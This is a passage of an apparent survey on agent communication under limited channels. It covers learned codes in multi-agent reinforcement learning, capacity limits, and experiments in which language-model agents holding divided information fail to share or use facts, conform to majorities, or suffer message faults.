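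When Sun and colleagues limited SLIM to four symbols, it scored −18.8 on this task, barely better than sending no messages. They did not tune SLIM for the task and also imposed a one-step delay, so the score may understate what it can do. Still, the result shows that a method that works well when messages contain a few real numbers may not work well when they contain only a few bits.

In an easier task, a speaker has four symbols to tell a listener which of three colours is the target. RAVEN solved the task in every run, while SLIM, with the same four symbols, solved it in only some runs. A designer could assign each colour its own symbol, and this hand-made code would have been an obvious baseline, but Sun and colleagues did not include it.

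RAVEN's exact search needs a teacher and a small number of joint actions. A second version learns without a teacher. During training, it compares what the receiver would do given the four symbols with what it would do given the sender's full internal state, and adjusts the symbols to bring the two closer. In a hunting task, this version succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 53% for the same network without messages. In the navigation task, it averaged −12.35, which keeps much of the benefit but is worse than the fixed code.

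### How close learned codes come to the limit

None of these experiments compares the reward from a code learned on a noisy link with the best reward the link allows. Most also lack the simpler baselines that would give a rough idea of how close the code comes to that limit.

| Study | Limit on the link | Did agents train with it? | Baseline without messages | Hand-made or error-correcting code |
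|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freed and colleagues | Flipped bits | Yes | Search task only | No |
| Seraj and colleagues | Flipped bits | Yes | From earlier work | No |
| *Communication-Constrained Priors* | Lost messages | Both matching and different losses | Yes, but unreliable | No |
| Canesse and colleagues | Few real numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Four symbols, some tests with losses | Symbols yes, losses no | Yes | No |
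| Pina and colleagues | Compressed real numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chauhan and Bera | Four symbols | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers mostly compare learning methods with one another or with silence, partly because finding the best joint policy is intractable in general. Channel capacity can't replace the best policy as a benchmark, because it describes long codes and doesn't directly give a reward. It also can't be calculated when a study counts real numbers instead of bits. In one comparison with silence, *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) reports 38.75% success with compressed messages and 13.75% with no messages. The messages clearly help, but the figures don't show whether the best possible result is 40% or 100%.

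Researchers can still narrow down the optimum without solving the whole problem. A hand-made code shows what is at least achievable, and a perfect link gives an estimate of the maximum. In Chauhan and Bera's two-arm task, agents with unlimited messages succeeded 98% of the time, so the hand-made two-bit code, at 94%, was near the estimated maximum. The learned code fell at least 37 percentage points short of what two bits allow. In their ground-vehicle task, the learned code came within two percentage points of perfect success.

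RAVEN's 91% is also encouraging, although the teacher is a trained network and may not be optimal. SAIC also did well, coming within 1% of a central controller. All of these links were error-free, and RAVEN and SAIC got close to their benchmarks by calculating the code before the agents learned to use it.

Freed and colleagues compared their agents with a calculated minimum of 6.64 bits, the amount needed to name one of 100 cells in a noise-free version of the goal-finding task. Agents with 20 bits or more did about as well as those sending real numbers, those with 10 or 5 bits did slightly worse, and those with 2 bits did far worse. They conclude that the agents used the channel efficiently. However, 6.64 bits is the minimum for identifying the goal exactly every time. It doesn't give the best possible average reward with 5 bits, so the gap to the optimum is still unknown.

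Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, come closest to putting a learned code and a theoretical limit side by side on a noisy channel. Agent 1 earns rewards by controlling a system and also has to send a message through its actions. Agent 2 sees only how the state changes. Wu and colleagues prove that the highest reliable rate is the maximum of

I(X; S⁺|S),

where S is the current state, X the action and S⁺ the next state. The maximum is over all rules that choose an action at random with probabilities depending only on the current state. If agent 1 must also maintain a given average reward, a convex optimisation gives the highest rate.

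For example, suppose agent 1 switches a lamp on or off at every step, the lamp obeys 95% of the time, and each step with the lamp on earns a reward of 1. If agent 1 always chooses "on", it earns an average of 0.95 per step but sends no information. If it chooses at random, it earns an average of 0.5 and can send up to 0.71 bits per step. To keep the average reward at 0.89, it can send at most h(0.11) − h(0.05), or about 0.21 bits per step, where h is the binary entropy function.

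Wu and colleagues also train a practical code, Act2Comm, by alternately improving its encoder and decoder. They report that it communicates reliably while keeping the reward at a chosen level, though control performance drops somewhat. Their theoretical limit assumes unlimited block length, so even the best short code will fall below it. The messages are random bits that agent 2 only has to decode, so the limit applies to delivering messages during a control task, not to the reward two agents could earn by acting on what they tell each other.

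## Language-model agents that each hold part of the information

Agents built on language models don't have to invent a code, because they already share a language such as English. They also rarely have to deal with flipped bits, because networks detect damaged packets and resend them. Physical noise therefore usually reaches the agents as a late or missing message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this on a test system in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They recorded no case of an agent accepting altered text when packets were corrupted, while a fixed delay produced a late message in 58% of runs and a timeout in 42%.

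Information still gets lost between the agents. A sender may leave out a fact, a summary may drop it, a length limit may cut it off, or the receiver may misread it.

### Which losses behave like channel noise

Simple noisy-channel models assume fresh randomness at every use. Messages that go missing at random fit this assumption, so repeating them helps.

If the sender omits a fact from its message, no error-correcting code can restore it. The receiver can also misread the message after the channel delivers it. A model that runs without randomness will misread the same text in the same way each time, and a second agent running the same model may well make the same mistake.

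| Loss | Is a noisy channel a good model? | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Random dropped or late messages | Yes, as message loss | Repetition or a second route |
| Text cut off at a length limit | Partly, since the loss depends on length and order | Shorter encoding, important facts first |
| Facts missing from a summary | No, the loss depends on content | Choosing facts by their effect on the decision |
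| Facts the sender leaves out | No, they never enter the channel | Rules about what to state |
| Misread or wrongly weighted facts | No, the error can repeat and both agents can share it | Clearer format, more reasoning |

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports that the limit on how much an agent can read shifts the point at which a network of agents tips towards or away from a claim, and that the claim's wording affects whether such a point exists.

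### Sending an opinion instead of the evidence

Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever connector it has seen. Exchanging these estimates gives neither agent new information, but if one agent sent a single bit identifying its connector, the other would know whether the two matched.

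Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measure this loss as

I(Y; U | S, P),

where Y is the right answer, U the agents' private observations, S what they all know and P their exact probability estimates. The loss is one bit in the connector example. It is zero if the private observations are independent once Y and S are known, as with sensors that fail independently.

In tests in November 2026, teams that pooled estimates got 44 of 60 order checks right. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications instead, the reader got all 60 right. The two Qwen3.5 models reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the format of the messages.

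Asking a question first can also save many bits. In a second task, one agent has an error code and the other has a table of yes-or-no answers, one for each possible code. Without knowing the code, the second agent has to send the whole table, which takes 1,024 bits if there are 1,024 entries. If the first agent names the code, 10 bits and a one-bit reply are enough. With tables of 16 or 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens (word fragments), the Qwen teams answered 74 of 100 cases correctly without asking and all 100 when they asked first. But when the sender packed the table into a hexadecimal string, it fitted within the limit, and asking first no longer had an advantage.

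Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges. Asking first therefore did not help, producing 35 correct answers compared with 37 for sending table entries unasked.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists study divided information with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the private facts reveal the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the method for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks, most with four agents and three options.

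In one task, the agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to one town and a tunnel to another, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns, but nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

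Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) later tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro on these tasks, and *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Model | Date of study | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts |
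|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2025 | 22% | 67% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | August 2026 | 9% | 38% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 8% | 43% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | Not given | 25% | 90% |

(The first row averages over individual agents and the others score the team's vote, so small differences mean little.)

Before discussion, agents did much worse than the roughly 33% they would get by guessing. Their errors are therefore far from independent. The shared facts lead all of them towards the same wrong option, and a majority vote makes this worse.

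To find out where information gets lost, Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had been shared. Only instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective. They scored 47% on three tasks where a single agent with all the facts scored 73%.

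Imel and colleagues searched the discussions for the agents' private facts and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of them in full. The search matched text, so it would have missed paraphrases, and the instructions limited each message to one or two sentences. But the tasks averaged one private fact per agent (253 of each), and every agent could send two messages, so there was usually room for the crucial fact, although the agents didn't know which of their facts it was. A reader given the full transcript chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 36% for a reader given no notes.

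Simple rules about what to say can recover much of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised accuracy to between 73% and 80% for three models that had scored below 18%, even though the agents were not told that their information differed.

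Babu and colleagues added a controller that chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask it for. For example, it can ask the agent that has spoken least for new evidence, or ask the agent that disagrees most to explain why. With a rule-based controller, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right. The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores with and without a controller may cover different tasks. Nearly all the scores with a controller are multiples of 1/45, while those without one are multiples of 1/195. The method can also try out several possible next messages before choosing one, which takes extra computation.

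Structured messages help in other tasks too. In *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five agents with private calendars looked for a common meeting time. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 22.5% of cases with free conversation and in 63% with organised notes and fixed phases for proposing and voting. In another task, two agents held different parts of the evidence for a factual question. Using separate message types for requests, evidence and answers raised the model's score only from 54.4 to 55.2, but shortened the conversation by 71%.

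### Agents that keep their disagreement to themselves

An agent may also suppress a correct opinion because the others disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority repeats the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. The third rate, γ, measures how strongly open disagreement moves beliefs towards the right answer. When only a few agents are right, their number changes in each round by a factor of

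1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.55. At c = 0.3 the minority grows by 27% per round, and at c = 0.7 it shrinks by 17%.

The researchers estimated these rates from the conversations of nine models by comparing each agent's public and private answers. The further c was above the threshold, the less discussion helped, both in their own hidden-profile task and in HiddenBench, but the pattern was unclear in a test with multi-step questions. Forcing agents to always conform nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion, and forcing them never to conform helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The formula underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority because it tracks opinions but not new evidence.

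Mansuri and colleagues also measured how often the evidence shared in a round was sufficient, and how often teams with sufficient evidence answered correctly. Models that reason at length before answering were better at using evidence but tended to share only what supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence but used it less well.

### Facts that agents receive but don't use

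Stating every fact isn't always enough. Imel and colleagues built tasks in which five facts support the right option, three support a rival and four are irrelevant, and they varied which of these sets of facts all the agents knew. In their scripted discussions, the agents stated every fact they knew. A separate reader then received all the facts, each labelled with the agents who had stated it.

When the supporting facts were private and the misleading ones shared, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 73% of the time. Removing the labels raised this to 97%. With the labels, the model had given extra weight to facts that four agents repeated, although all four had received the same facts.

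The researchers also tested memories limited to 60% of the text. In the same arrangement, keeping the facts that the fewest agents had stated gave 90% to 97% accuracy, while keeping the facts mentioned first gave 11% to 31%. When the misleading facts were private and the supporting ones shared, keeping the least-stated facts gave 18% to 40%, and keeping the first-mentioned facts gave 92% to 96%. A fixed loss rate can't describe this kind of compression, because its effect depends on which agents hold which facts.

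Long calculations can also cause errors, even when an agent has all the information it needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly from the same messages.

In *Silo-Bench* (March 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues report much larger losses. They divided the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. On the hardest group of problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 80% as a single agent with all the data and 41% as a team of two. With proportionally more data, a single agent solved 27% and a team of fifty solved 0%.

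The researchers' logs show a more mixed picture than their conclusion that agents gather enough information but can't combine it. In 28.6% of the runs they analysed, agents received all the data and calculated the wrong answer, a clear failure to use it. In 37.2%, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. Some runs had both problems. In HiddenBench, where a few sentences settle the question, most of the loss occurs because agents don't state facts. Failing to use the facts matters more when agents have to process a lot of data.

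### What happens when messages go missing or change

Zhou and colleagues disrupted messages in 100 web, software and office tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. In one team structure, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that decides. A "flat" version adds a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent. In a third structure, a supervisor assigns the work, checks the evidence and decides.

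The main experiment applied one fault in each of 15,882 runs, so that a message was missing, too late, incomplete, altered or out of date. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of these runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervised team. When the worker's evidence went missing, the direct link raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over the chain. When the request to the worker went missing, the difference was at most half a percentage point, because there was no evidence to send by either route.

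These figures don't show how teams would perform at a given rate of message loss. Every run contained a fault, and the main experiment left the flat team's second route intact. Some tasks also required the agents to receive the supporting evidence, so a team could fail despite giving the right answer.

In matched runs, switching to the flat structure turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%.

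Some types of fault are easier to notice than others. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate warning, compared with 26% of those caused by altered messages and none of those caused by missing evidence messages. As with bits, a receiver can handle a visible loss more easily than hidden damage.

The most harmful fault also varied with the task. In flat teams, altered evidence caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but 3.1% of software repairs, while incomplete evidence caused failure in 53% of shopping runs and 100% of software repairs. A team that cannot check everything should therefore choose which parts of a message to protect based on the task.

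In a smaller test, resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice. This did little for damaged content, because forwarding another copy of altered evidence only repeated the error. The receiver had to check whether the message contained the expected evidence and, if it didn't, get the evidence again from the source. That raised success from 56% to 100% for incomplete messages and from 50% to 100% for evidence about the wrong item.

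Recovery also needs a route that the fault has not reached. With both protections in place, the chain succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault corrupted only the first evidence message, and in none when it also affected the replacement. The flat team still succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected the replacement, by using its second route, but it failed every time when the fault reached that route too.
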